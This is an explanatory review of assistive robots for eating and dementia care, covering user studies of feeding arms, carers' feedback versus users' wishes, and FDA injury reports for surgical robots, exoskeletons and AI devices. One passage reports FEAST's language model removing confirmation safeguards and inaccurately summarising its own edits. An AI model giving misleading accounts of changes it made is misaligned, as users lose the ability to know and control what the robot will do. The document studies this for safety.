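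A force limit can also leave the arm stuck. In the third participant's meal, the fork hit the plate and stayed pressed against it. Because the force was already over the limit, every later movement failed immediately, including the one that would have lifted the fork. Researchers raised the arm by hand, and the team later added an automatic 1 cm lift. A force limit used near a face needs a similar exception so that the arm can still back away from whatever it is pressing on.

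A separate program called a watchdog checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and emergency stop are connected and that nobody has pressed the stop. If the arm receives no all-clear message for half a second, it halts. At its top speed near the mouth, 12 cm per second, it could travel up to 6 cm in that time. During the fourth participant's meal, the force sensor repeatedly lost its wireless connection, and each time the arm stopped until the connection returned. These stops interrupted the meal, but the arm cannot keep to a 1-newton limit without measuring force.

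The failed emergency stop shows a gap in these checks. A connected button can still fail to send a signal when pressed, and only a test press would reveal the fault. Because adapters wear out, someone would need to repeat that test before each meal.

### Ten meals in Ko's home

Ko then ate ten meals with the robot at home over five consecutive days, some in bed and some in his wheelchair. The arm delivered at least 80% of bites by itself in six meals and picked up at least 80% by itself in five. Ko steered the arm for much of the rest.

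The lighting caused a problem that had not come up on campus. Reflections from Ko's forehead produced false face detections, and at one meal a carer put a cap on his head to stop them. In some light the detector was so unreliable that Ko did not want the arm "nearing my eyes" on its own. He steered it to his mouth himself, which took many separate commands. He then found a waiting position from which the arm could bring the fork to his mouth by turning a single joint, so he needed only one button.

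No designer had planned for this ingenious solution, which meant that the camera no longer checked where Ko's mouth was. The arm's force limits still applied, but Ko had to judge for himself whether he and the arm were lined up correctly. He also never got the automatic approach to come from below his eyeline, despite repeated adjustments.

An occupational therapist judged that the robot had moved Ko from full dependence at meals to needing someone on standby. He could eat while watching television or while a carer did the laundry, but not while working, because using the robot took too much of his attention.

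### What users asked for

Jenamani and colleagues at Cornell began work on FEAST by interviewing 21 people who need help eating, including the two community researchers, Aimee Whitneck and Benjamin Howe. The team interviewed participants online and showed them staged videos of a robot succeeding with one person and failing with another. Participants then described what they would need in their own lives.

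Participants made 46 kinds of request, some of which contradicted each other. One participant wanted the robot to move as fast as possible for most of its path, while another had a breathing tube in the neck and had to eat slowly. One wanted the robot to make more decisions at social meals. Another said that pressing a switch and then waiting felt like losing control. A participant with a progressive disease expected to need different settings as the disease advanced.

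One participant said the robot should not try to feed them when they had turned to look at something. By default, FEAST locates the user's head once and then moves to a set distance from the mouth, so if the user then turns, the fork could still go to where the mouth was. When FEAST places food inside the mouth, as it does for Howe, it tracks the head continuously.

By the team's own count, FEAST can meet 36 of the 46 kinds of request and the Washington system can meet 17. The count measures how many options each system offers, not how reliably those options work.

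### Checking a change before the robot uses it

FEAST stores each task as a behaviour tree, a structured plan of actions with adjustable settings. The plan for picking up a bite, for example, has settings for speed, for how long to wait before continuing automatically and for whether to ask for confirmation. A request in plain language changes the tree in four steps:

1. A large language model turns the request into proposed edits, each naming an action, a setting and a new value.
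2. Ordinary software checks that the named actions and settings exist. If they do not, the model tries again, up to three times.
3. The software rejects any edit that falls outside the fixed ranges and permitted additions described earlier.
4. The language model writes a short summary of the changes for the user.

In a separate evaluation, an occupational therapist new to the system asked it to hold the face wiper 3 cm away. The software rejected the request because that distance was outside the permitted range. These checks show that an edit is allowed, but not that the user wanted it.

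Howe once entered "Top show continue confirmation pages on the web interface", probably meaning "Stop", but the model set the robot to ask for confirmation. He only had to make some extra clicks as a result. If the model had mistakenly turned confirmation off, it would have removed a safeguard, and the checks would have allowed it.

The therapist's session came closer to a real hazard. The therapist asked the robot to bring each bite without waiting for a signal. Twice, the model instead removed the confirmation page and reported that the robot would no longer wait, although it still waited for an open mouth. The therapist discovered this by asking the system a question, and a third request removed that wait too. Each edit was within the limits, but if all of them remained in force, the fork would have approached without a button press or an open mouth to show that the user was ready.

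The model can also treat a user's mistake as a fault in the robot. Howe had been accidentally selecting ketchup on the screen for his apple slices. When he told FEAST not to dip them in ketchup, it reduced the dipping depth. FEAST had only one dipping setting for all foods, so this change could also have undone his earlier request for more ketchup on his chicken.

### Six meals with FEAST

Whitneck and Howe each ate three meals at home: one alone, one while watching television and one in company. FEAST picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts, or 87%, and delivered it in 70 of 76. Researchers intervened 18 times, and users asked them 20 questions. Seven interventions concerned hardware, eight the web page, two the robot's skills and one its personal settings.

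This last figure overstates the language model's performance because it leaves out errors that users corrected themselves. In the sip-button mix-up described earlier, Whitneck needed five requests and two questions to get the settings right. When Whitneck asked partway through what the default was, the model answered that it was a button, but that setting came from the model's own earlier mistake.

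Howe signalled the robot by holding his mouth open for five seconds, so that talking would not trigger it. The language model writes a short program to detect such a gesture, using three to five examples of it and three to five of other behaviour. Howe's detector classified 83% of his examples correctly, which is consistent with five out of six. He created it for a social meal, which consisted of a protein shake, and all five drink deliveries succeeded. This is encouraging, but the meal involved far too little conversation to show how often the detector would respond by mistake.

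The team also tested eight gestures with three non-disabled people wearing straps that restricted their movement. Detectors tuned to each person scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means no missed gestures and no false alarms, compared with 0.63 for untuned ones. The team measured these scores on the examples it had collected to build the detectors, so performance on new movements could be worse.

Limits chosen for safety did not always suit the user. Whitneck asked FEAST to bring everything as close as possible, and it stopped at the permitted minimum of 7 cm from the mouth. This was still too far, so a researcher lowered the minimum to 6 cm during the meal. At the social meal, Whitneck set the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing automatically but still felt rushed by the countdown. The published range for this kind of timer ends there, so a longer, more cautious wait was not available.

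In the most serious failure, the arm fell while switching between control programs after giving Howe a drink, possibly because of a drop in voltage. It also fell during another of his meals, which the team abandoned and left out of the count of 18 interventions. The team suspected interference between a router and a power supply, and tested the system thoroughly before continuing. Howe can barely move his head and neck, so he could not have dodged a falling arm.

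### Command at each step, or adapt within limits

The Washington system leaves the user to start each step and catch mistakes as they happen. FEAST lets the user change the robot so that it makes fewer mistakes, within limits set in advance. The difference is one of emphasis, since the Washington arm has auto-continue and FEAST lets users choose a bite by hand. Some of the recorded failures would have been less likely with the other design:

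| Recorded failure | How it ended | Would the other design have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington: arm returned to the face after a wrong button press | User sent it away | Probably; FEAST normally waits for an open mouth |
| Washington: false face detections | User steered the arm | Partly; FEAST ignores faces outside an expected area, but a reflection on the forehead may fall inside it |
| Washington: arm made a large swing | Emergency stop or software shutdown | No |
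| FEAST: robot mistook leaning for a nod and took the drink away | User switched to a button | Yes; the Washington arm normally leaves only on command |
| FEAST: language model changed the wrong settings | User asked questions and reworded the request | Yes; Washington users set values directly in a menu |
| FEAST: arm fell | Researchers intervened | No |

Requiring a command for every step has a drawback that the table does not show, because eating occupies many of the abilities people use to give commands. The first Washington participant controlled his phone by voice, so he could not send the arm away until he had finished chewing and the conversation had paused. Ko pressed buttons by sucking on a mouth-operated joystick, which can cause choking if the user is chewing. To send the arm away, he also had to move his head around the fork to reach the joystick. The fifth participant forgot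 that she had to press anything, and the fork stayed at her mouth for about a minute.

FEAST avoids much of this by retreating when it senses that the user has taken the bite. If it retreats by mistake, the user loses a sip or has to ask again, whereas an approach by mistake can bring a fork to the face of someone who is coughing. The logs therefore support letting a feeding arm withdraw on weak evidence but approach only on a clear signal from the user.

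The same distinction would improve FEAST's checks. The software could immediately accept any edit that makes the robot slower, adds a question or lengthens a wait. Before accepting an edit that removes a signal, it could show the user exactly what would still have to happen before the fork moved, and ask for confirmation. The software should generate this description from the behaviour tree, because a summary by the language model can repeat the model's misunderstanding.

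### Few users and many helpers

Only eight people ate the meals in the Washington and Cornell studies. Neither paper reports an injury, but eight people are too few to rule out an injury rate as high as 31% among similar users. All three people who ate at home were co-authors who had helped develop the robots, so they knew what the machines could do and had reasons to want them to succeed. The other five, who took part on campus, are better evidence of how newcomers would cope, and their usability ratings ranged from F to A+.

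The Washington robot also changed during the campus study. The first participant used one version, the next two and Ko used a faster one, and the last two used a third, so no version fed more than three people. FEAST was designed to let users adjust their own robots, and they did so from meal to meal, which leaves even less experience with any one set of settings.

Researchers were present throughout. At the campus meals, one ate with the participant, one took notes and one monitored the software. The Cornell team entered the table height and the expected position of the user's head for each new setting, and kept a second emergency stop within reach. Ko said that if the researchers had not been there waiting for him, he would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and then taken another.

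Researchers could also loosen the robots' safety limits. They lowered Whitneck's minimum distance. During the fourth Washington participant's meal, the new rule against large swings rejected the only path the arm could find, so a researcher stopped the software, raised the limit and restarted it. In a home without researchers, the meal would have ended unless a carer could change the limit, and the carer would need to know when that was safe.

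## When the carer gives the feedback

Some robots may have to get most of their feedback from a carer because the user cannot speak, is too tired by the end of a meal to answer questions, or has dementia and forgets what the robot has just asked. Speech recognition can also fail with users who do speak. *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2025) describes a therapy robot designed in consultation with 16 carers and professionals. The five people with dementia who tried the robot enjoyed it, but it often failed to recognise what they said.

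### What a carer's button press can mean

Suppose a feeding arm waits near the user's mouth until somebody presses "next bite", and the carer presses it. The carer may have seen the user's mouth open, and so be acting as an interpreter of the user's wishes. Or the carer may think the user has eaten too little today, and so be acting as a judge of the user's interests. Or the carer may want the meal to end because they have to leave at one o'clock, which makes them a second user of the robot, with interests of their own.

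The software records the same press each time. If it treats every press as the user's wish, it will learn that the user likes to eat quickly, and more presses will only increase its statistical confidence in that conclusion.

A carer's own interests still matter. *Carers using assistive technology in dementia care at home* notes that carers usually decide whether to buy, maintain or abandon such technology. Carers may soon abandon a robot that adds to their work.

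### Interviews in an assisted-living community

In *A Community-Centered Design Framework for Robot-Assisted Feeding Systems*, Bhattacharjee, Cabrera and colleagues (2019) observed a shared meal and interviewed five wheelchair users and the five carers who fed them. Fifteen experts, including occupational therapists and speech-language pathologists, answered a questionnaire.

The carers said they wait for an open mouth or a nod, or ask whether the person is ready. One had noticed that a man "wants his mouth to be full". A carer acting as an interpreter would give him large bites, but one acting as a judge might give him smaller ones in case he choked. One of the wheelchair users asked for small pieces because she found larger ones hard to chew and swallow.

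Users and carers were more likely to disagree about pace. One user felt that carers sometimes hurry, and hoped that "the robot would adjust more to our time". Another thought that users should set the speed themselves. One expert said that feeding someone takes a lot of time and leaves no chance to do anything else, and another said that carers may rush to finish. A robot that learnt its pace from a hurried carer would repeat the problem the first user described. That user and one other also wanted an emergency stop button.

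These reactions came from people in one community who watched a video of a feeding robot, so they show what people expected rather than how they would behave with a robot at every meal.

*Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India*, a more recent study, found that users and carers shared some wishes. One person with dementia liked the idea that a robot "could inform someone where I am if I fall". Participants also suggested alerting carers to restlessness and wandering, but a user who welcomes help after a fall may not want a report every time they pace the room.

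### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Relatives often have to choose treatment for a patient who cannot, so medical researchers have studied how well they predict the patient's wishes. Typically, the researchers ask patients what they would want in an imagined illness and separately ask a relative to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs. The relatives were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Relatives chosen by the patient did no better than legally assigned next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not significantly improve their accuracy.

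Results for dementia vary widely. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reports a median accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. In one study, relatives correctly predicted 68% of choices about a feeding tube. In another, of 60 pairs, average accuracy was only 39%. A third study covered moving into residential care, a decision closer to daily life. Relatives were right for 79.5% of people without cognitive impairment but only 62.5% of people with it, who are the most likely to need someone to interpret their wishes.

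Clayton and colleagues also describe a study in which relatives generally knew which values mattered to the person but underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24 values. A robot trained on such relatives' feedback might learn that the user likes to choose each bite, but be too quick to choose for them to save time.

A high percentage of correct answers can also hide poor prediction. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports how well relatives predicted whether patients would choose a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment after an imagined stroke. The relatives were right for 192 of 200 patients, or 96%. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" every time would have been right for 97.5%. The relatives identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

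Carers could do equally badly at meals without anyone noticing. If a user wants 95 of 100 bites, a carer who always presses "next bite" will be right 95% of the time but will miss all five refusals.

People who are asked what a patient would want also tend to apply their own judgment. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study in which 78% of those making decisions for a patient focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers asked 26 people with experience of such decisions about software that predicts what a patient would want. Five would not use it because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people wanted to follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely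 set aside their own.

### How carers rate another person's life

The wording of a question can affect whether carers give their own view or answer as they think the person would. Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives in explaining the difference*, reviewed 96 studies in which people with dementia and a proxy, usually a relative, both rated the person's quality of life. Proxies generally gave lower ratings, by an average of 0.53 standard deviations when they gave their own view and 0.25 when they answered as they thought the person would. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a typical proxy's rating would fall at about the 30th percentile of people's ratings of themselves in the first case and about the 40th in the second.

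Part of this improvement may not be real. On one questionnaire, where proxies had to answer as the person would, they gave higher ratings than the people themselves. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so the interpreters may look more accurate than they were. However, the gap was smaller for interpreters on all three measures that researchers had used with both kinds of question. A robot's software should therefore distinguish between "Would she want it slower?" and "Should it go slower?", and store the question with the answer.

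Engel and colleagues note that proxies agree with patients more about visible things, such as mobility, than about feelings, and may fail to recognise pain. Knowing someone for a long time does not necessarily solve this. *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia* (Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues, 2020), a survey in Japan, found that home-care nurses' ratings matched people's own more closely than relatives' ratings did.

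### From treatment choices to mouthfuls

The medical figures apply only loosely to care robots. More than 90% of the scenarios in the review by Shalowitz and colleagues concerned treatment to save or prolong life, and the relatives never saw whether their predictions came true. A carer at a meal predicts when the user will be ready for a bite, and sees within seconds whether the user's mouth opens. With this practice, carers may learn to time bites with much better than 68% accuracy. They will probably improve less at judging whether a sleeve hurts a shoulder, because a user who cannot speak or pull away may give no visible sign that the carer is wrong.

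Researchers could test how well a carer's feedback matches the user's own. The carer could watch the user on a screen and press a button whenever the user seemed ready for a bite, while the user pressed another button out of the carer's sight. But only users who can signal reliably could take part, and they least need a carer to interpret for them. For a user with advanced dementia, researchers may have no independent answer to compare with the carer's.

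### The Stretch robot in New Hampshire

Researchers at the University of New Hampshire (UNH) are testing a wheeled robot called Stretch in the homes of people with dementia. Their pilot study involves five families for about six months each, according to *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025).

The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* describes one couple in the project, Brian and Brenda Marquis. Brian has a traumatic brain injury and dementia, and Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. Several times a day, the robot rolls into the living room to remind Brian to eat, drink or take his medicine, or to ask whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, it plays a video for him to follow. It prompts him to wash only after he has entered the bathroom. Brian says the prompts "set me free almost", and Brenda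 can now leave him with the robot while she shops or plays mahjong.

The robot follows a "programmed care protocol", and a copy hangs on the couple's wall. Brian's "yes" starts a video, but neither account describes the robot changing the protocol in response to his or Brenda's answers. Momotaz Begum, who leads the technical work, says the team finds out what support each participant wants and adapts the software to provide it. So the researchers, rather than the robot, do most of the learning from the families. Her colleague Sajay Arthanat says the software can sometimes recognise patterns and start helping by itself. That may involve learning from a resident's movements, but he does not mention learning from anyone's approval or correction.

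Having researchers make the changes is slow, but it lets someone ask both partners about each change. One participant in the project wanted a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes for walks, but later found it intrusive because he felt he already knew what to do. Downs's *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care* lists suitable footwear among the goals for one of two pairs in the project. A robot that learnt only from progress towards that goal would keep giving the reminder as long as it worked, however much the user disliked it.

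Downs also describes a rule for helping people use the microwave. If someone stands in front of it for more than a set number of seconds, the software treats this as a sign of confusion, and the robot comes over to play an instructional video. The rule could also send the robot to someone who is just waiting for soup to heat. Downs concludes that the robot eased carers' burden and made the people they cared for more independent, but acknowledges that the sample was small.

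### Robots that carers teach

*An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (Zhao, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets carers shape what a social robot says. Before a session, the carer or the user uploads photographs and notes about the user's life, habits and emotional triggers. A language model uses this material, along with the user's words and pictures of the user's face, to write what the robot says. The user chooses which photograph to discuss and can ask to move on, so they can steer the conversation away from a holiday that the carer wrongly remembers as a happy one.

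The team tested the system on 11 people with early dementia and gave users and carers separate questionnaires. Separate questionnaires are a useful precaution because a carer may enjoy hearing an old story more than the user enjoys telling it.

*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study at Georgia Tech that will invite relatives, nurses and other carers of older adults to teach movements to a pair of robot arms by guiding them through household tasks. Most carers will do this over two or three visits, depending on their group. Before relying on what the arms have learnt, carers can watch the arms repeat it or preview it in augmented reality. The team will measure how well the arms perform and how carers rate the system, but it does not plan to collect ratings from the older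 people, so the arms could score well even if the way they help suits only the carer.

*Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025) uses a language model in the role of a carer to word the robot's help for a person with dementia, which ranges from simple encouragement to explicit instructions. The model can imitate how carers talk, but it lacks a real carer's knowledge of the particular person.

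Even a record of how often someone uses a robot may reflect the carer's behaviour. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) left a therapy robot with nine people with dementia for a week. The participants completed nearly half of the daily sessions, but relatives often helped to start them. A robot that scheduled sessions according to past use might partly be learning when the relatives were free.

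### When the user and the carer disagree

The simplest rule is that the user's current signal should always be able to stop the robot. The user feels what the robot is doing, including pain that a carer may miss, and stopping a feeding arm usually causes only a short delay.

Refusal of food in dementia is a hard case for this rule, because some users could become malnourished if every refusal ended the meal. Someone who turns away from a spoon may be full, dislike the dish, have a sore mouth or no longer recognise the food. A refusal need only end the current mouthful. The robot can withdraw, tell the carer and offer food again later, without recording a lasting dislike. If the user of an exoskeleton signals it to stop in mid-stride, it should end the movement in the safest way available.

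The best argument for letting the carer override the user is that the user may not understand a danger. In one New Hampshire household, a man recovering from a hip fracture sometimes tries to get out of bed at night. His wish to get up should not be decisive, because he could fall. The family needs an alert, so that a person can come to him without a robot restraining him.

Food refusal is an even harder case for the carer's override. A carer worried about weight loss might want the arm to keep trying when the user's mouth is closed. That would be force-feeding, and the user could choke. A carer in a hurry could also cite safety as a reason to speed up the meal. A narrower override would avoid much of this danger by letting the carer pause the arm, slow it down or reduce the size of the bites, but not send a fork towards someone who was refusing it.

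A third approach is to store the user's and the carer's feedback separately and show any disagreement to a person. Suppose a feeding robot repeatedly asks which of two speeds is better. The user tires easily and answers only five times in a week, choosing the slower speed four times. The carer answers 45 times and chooses the faster speed 36 times. If the software pools the answers, the faster speed gets 37 of the 50, or 74%, and the robot speeds up. Stored separately, the answers show that the user chose the slower speed 80% of the time and the carer chose the faster speed 80% of the time. Social care already has a model for this in the Adult Social Care Outcome Toolkit, a questionnaire that, according to Engel and colleagues, asks proxies both for their own opinion and for how they think the person would answer.

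However, someone has to read the record of disagreements, and in many homes that would be the carer, who is involved in them. A meal also can't wait for a clinician's next visit. If a user refuses food every day, the record may show the conflict but not its cause, though it could still contain clues. For example, a user who refuses only hard foods might have a sore mouth, and one who began refusing food after the carer raised the feeding speed might find the meal too fast.

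These approaches are compatible if they apply to different decisions. The user's signal can stop the current movement, and the carer can make the robot more cautious immediately. A change that makes the robot faster or more insistent should wait until the user agrees. If the user cannot agree, someone other than the carer who requested the change should first review both the user's and the carer's feedback. For a couple living alone, that might be a visiting nurse. Until the nurse comes, the arm would stay slow and the carer would have to put up with longer meals.

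## What injury and malfunction reports show

When a robot hurts someone at home, the only witness may be a carer, who has no duty to report it to a regulator. Even so, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million reports a year of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions suspected to involve medical devices, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. These reports cover far more patients than any trial of a care robot, but in much less detail.

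### Who reports, and what they report

A manufacturer must report to the FDA when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it recurred. Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they need not report malfunctions. These duties don't apply to private homes. If a feeding arm or powered wheelchair injures someone at home, the FDA will learn of it only if the user, a carer or a clinician reports it voluntarily, or the manufacturer finds out.

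The FDA has published these reports in a database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. A report can give the device's model and age, the date and place of the event, who was operating the device, and codes for what went wrong with the device and the patient. It also has space for a written account and the manufacturer's comments. In March 2026 the FDA launched a new system to replace MAUDE and its other databases. According to the FDA's *eMDR System Enhancements*, device reports were scheduled to move to the new system in July, with no change to the format in which companies submit them.

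A report records a suspicion, and the sender can deny that the device was to blame. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate how often harm occurs, to follow changes over time or to compare devices. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = number of uses × harm per use × share of harm reported

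Ten injury reports could come from 100 injuries if people reported a tenth of them, or from 20 if they reported half. Several reports can also describe the same incident. Even if the number of injuries were known, calculating the risk per use would require knowing how often people used the device.

*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes research that found the FDA had let some companies send late, incomplete and inaccurate information. The researchers estimated that this hid at least 12,000 adverse events.

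### Surgical robots

Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed 10,624 MAUDE reports from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Manufacturers and distributors had sent about 98% of them. Most of the malfunctions harmed nobody, as the figures for the five main types show:

| Problem | Reports | Classed as injuries | Classed as deaths |
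|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Instruments sparked, or their insulating covers failed | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Instruments moved or switched on unintentionally, or did not work | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| The system reported an error | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| The surgeon's view failed or blurred | 275 | 18 | 0 |

The third row matters most for robots that learn, because such a robot could move an instrument without a command if it wrongly predicted what the surgeon wanted. In these older robots, which followed the surgeon's hands, the fault was often mechanical. Of the 1,078 reports, 400 mentioned a broken part, such as a cable.

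The written accounts often contain too little detail to identify a cause. Alemzadeh and colleagues found little or no information in most of the reports of deaths. They also found 160 reports in which the sender described an injury but classed the event as a malfunction or "other".

The figures also show how changes in reporting can distort a trend. Reports averaged about 550 per 100,000 operations between 2004 and 2011 and rose to about 1,000 in 2013, but reports of injury and death stayed near 83 per 100,000 from 2007 onwards. The robots had probably not become twice as unreliable, since the manufacturer changed how it reported broken cables in 2012, and bad publicity in early 2013 may have prompted more people to report problems.

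The newest large analysis, *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025), covers January 2015 to June 2025. It counted 66,651 reports from an estimated 15.9 million operations with the da Vinci, the surgical robot that SRT-H controlled. There were 55.2 reports of injury and 3.1 of death per 100,000 operations. The total of 58.3 is 30% below the earlier 83, but safer robots, easier operations and less complete reporting could each explain the drop.

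Hsieh and Huang also found that the rate of reported injuries was about 30 times as high for the da Vinci SP, which works through a single opening, as for the X and Xi models, and the rate of reported deaths was about six times as high. These ratios justify an investigation but do not show that the SP is more dangerous, because surgeons may use it for different operations and hospitals may report its problems more diligently. Hsieh and Huang call for registries, which would track patients from the start instead of relying on somebody to report harm.

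Clinical studies can give a true rate because researchers know how many operations took place. Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani (2025), in *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system*, pooled such studies and found that malfunctions injured about 10 in 100,000 patients. This is less than a fifth of Hsieh and Huang's figure, even though MAUDE misses many injuries. The two figures are compatible because MAUDE also includes injuries caused by a surgeon's mistake or the ordinary risks of an operation.

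Joint-replacement robots have similar problems. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found that hardware failures during surgery made up 304 of 546 events. In Australia, reports about joint-replacement robots tripled from 16 in 2024 to 48 in 2025, according to *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*. Usable counts of operations existed only for the two financial years from 2022 to 2024, so nobody can tell whether the risk per operation rose.

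### Falls, fractures and skin injuries with exoskeletons

*Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* summarises a search of MAUDE and the medical literature on exoskeletons for walking over ground, which found malfunctions, damage to users' skin and other tissue, and two fractures. Clinical studies give more detail, but only 36 of the 87 studies in *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* (2021) gave any information about adverse effects.

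Only one of those studies reported falls, involving three people. The review attributes one person's fall to programming errors in the exoskeleton. An earlier review, *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* (2015), describes what is probably the same study but says that programming errors made two people fall a total of three times. The third person fell more than ten times because of faulty crutches. An overhead tether caught all three, so the falls did much less damage than they might have at home.

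Some of the fractures happened without a fall. In *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* (2024), a randomised trial, two participants were found to have fractures after first standing and stepping in the exoskeleton. X-rays suggested that both might already have had an undetected break in the heel bone. The team began to X-ray every candidate's feet, and no more exoskeleton-related fractures occurred. Serious adverse events of all kinds were about as common with the exoskeleton (12 of 78 people) as with standard care (14 of 83).

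Screening does not catch every fragile bone. *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* describes a participant who broke both heel bones after three sessions, even though an experienced physiotherapist had completed the screening checks. Bones below a spinal cord injury lose density, and the heel takes a sharp load at each step. A wearer with no feeling in their feet might rate a gait as comfortable even when it loads the heels this sharply.

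Skin injuries and pain are much more common than falls or fractures. In *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability*, a study of the ABLE exoskeleton, assessors recorded 81 adverse events in 242 sessions but attributed only eight to the device. None was serious, and nobody fell or broke a bone. If the sessions were independent, the absence of falls would still be consistent with falls in as many as 1.2% of sessions, or more than one a year for someone training twice a week.

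A later trial, *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability* (2025), compared the same exoskeleton with passive leg braces over 100 sessions each. It recorded 17 adverse events with the exoskeleton and 31 with the braces. Counting only exoskeleton injuries would not have shown that the braces also hurt people.

*Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation* (2026), which covers 38 studies, found that minor harms such as redness, pain and fatigue were most common when patients first wore a device or after their training became more intense. Robot software that raises the intensity automatically could cause the same problems when no therapist is expecting them.

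### Devices that contain a trained model

The Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) examined TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the software gained a machine-learning feature in 2021, the agency received at least 100 more reports through November 2025. These later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people. In most of these cases, TruDi had allegedly shown the surgeon an instrument in the wrong place.

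The number of reports increased, but the cause is in dispute. Two patients who had strokes allege in lawsuits that the AI contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says there is no credible evidence of a link. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and both suits were still in progress when it published. Without the number of operations before and after the change, the reports cannot show whether the risk per operation rose.

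Even if the patients are right, their injuries would not show that a device learned the wrong thing from its user. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. The alleged mistake was about where an instrument was, not what the surgeon wanted. Reuters describes a model that was trained before use, not one that changes in response to the surgeon's corrections.

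Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. At least 115 of these, or about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern faults unrelated to AI, such as a cracked case or a flat battery, so the total is a poor measure of problems with AI.

Sixteen reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one such event, and that some of the other reports involved the display of data. This conclusion comes from the company that sells the monitors, which declined to explain each incident fully.

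A recall is firmer evidence of a defect than a report, because someone has judged the problem serious enough to correct. Reuters cites research that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that such products may reach patients too early, but the figures combine devices that never change with the few that might learn from their users.

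### One choking accident with several possible causes

Suppose a feeding arm delivers a mouthful to a user who is leaning forward to cough. The user chokes and goes to hospital. The week before, a hurried carer had pressed "next bite" whenever the user leaned forward, and the software had learnt that leaning forward meant the user was ready to eat.

The manufacturer's report might state that the patient choked during a meal, and that engineers tested the arm and found no malfunction. Both statements would be true. The motors worked, the fork never exceeded its force limit, and the software followed its rules. A reader might blame the food, the patient's difficulty swallowing or the carer's supervision, and would have no reason to suspect what the robot had learnt.

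MAUDE has no separate field for the software version, the robot's estimate of what the user wanted or the feedback that shaped that estimate. The person filing the report could add these details to the written account, but only if the robot had stored them. These accounts can be brief. In an example from *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot*, a surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery, and the patient died, but the account does not include what was on the screen. If a robot had chosen where to cut, an account that short could not show whether the robot had misread the tissue or its instructions.

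The usual categories do not help much either. *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* lists the FDA's nine risks of exoskeletons, which include use error and malfunctions that cause unintended movement. But a robot may misinterpret its user without any broken part or any mistake by the user. People could put the choking accident in different categories, or explain it without mentioning the device.

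Delay can destroy the remaining evidence. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report an event after they learn of it, according to the FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices Under Emergency Use Authorization (EUA)*. A feeding robot that updates its model after each of three daily meals would change it 90 times in 30 days. If the robot kept only the latest version, engineers could not test the model that was in use during the event.

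### What an incident log should record

Zhang and colleagues could connect a disturbed step to a recognition error in a powered leg because they had programmed the error themselves. After a real accident, investigators need a log that lets them reconstruct the error:

| Record | In the choking accident | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor signals before and during the event | A lean and the sound of coughing | Did a sensor fail? |
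| The probability of each goal, and the threshold for acting | "Wants a bite" at 94%, with a threshold of 80% | What did the software infer? |
| Commands, movement, force and any action by a safety filter | A normal approach with little force | Did the arm do what the software told it to? |
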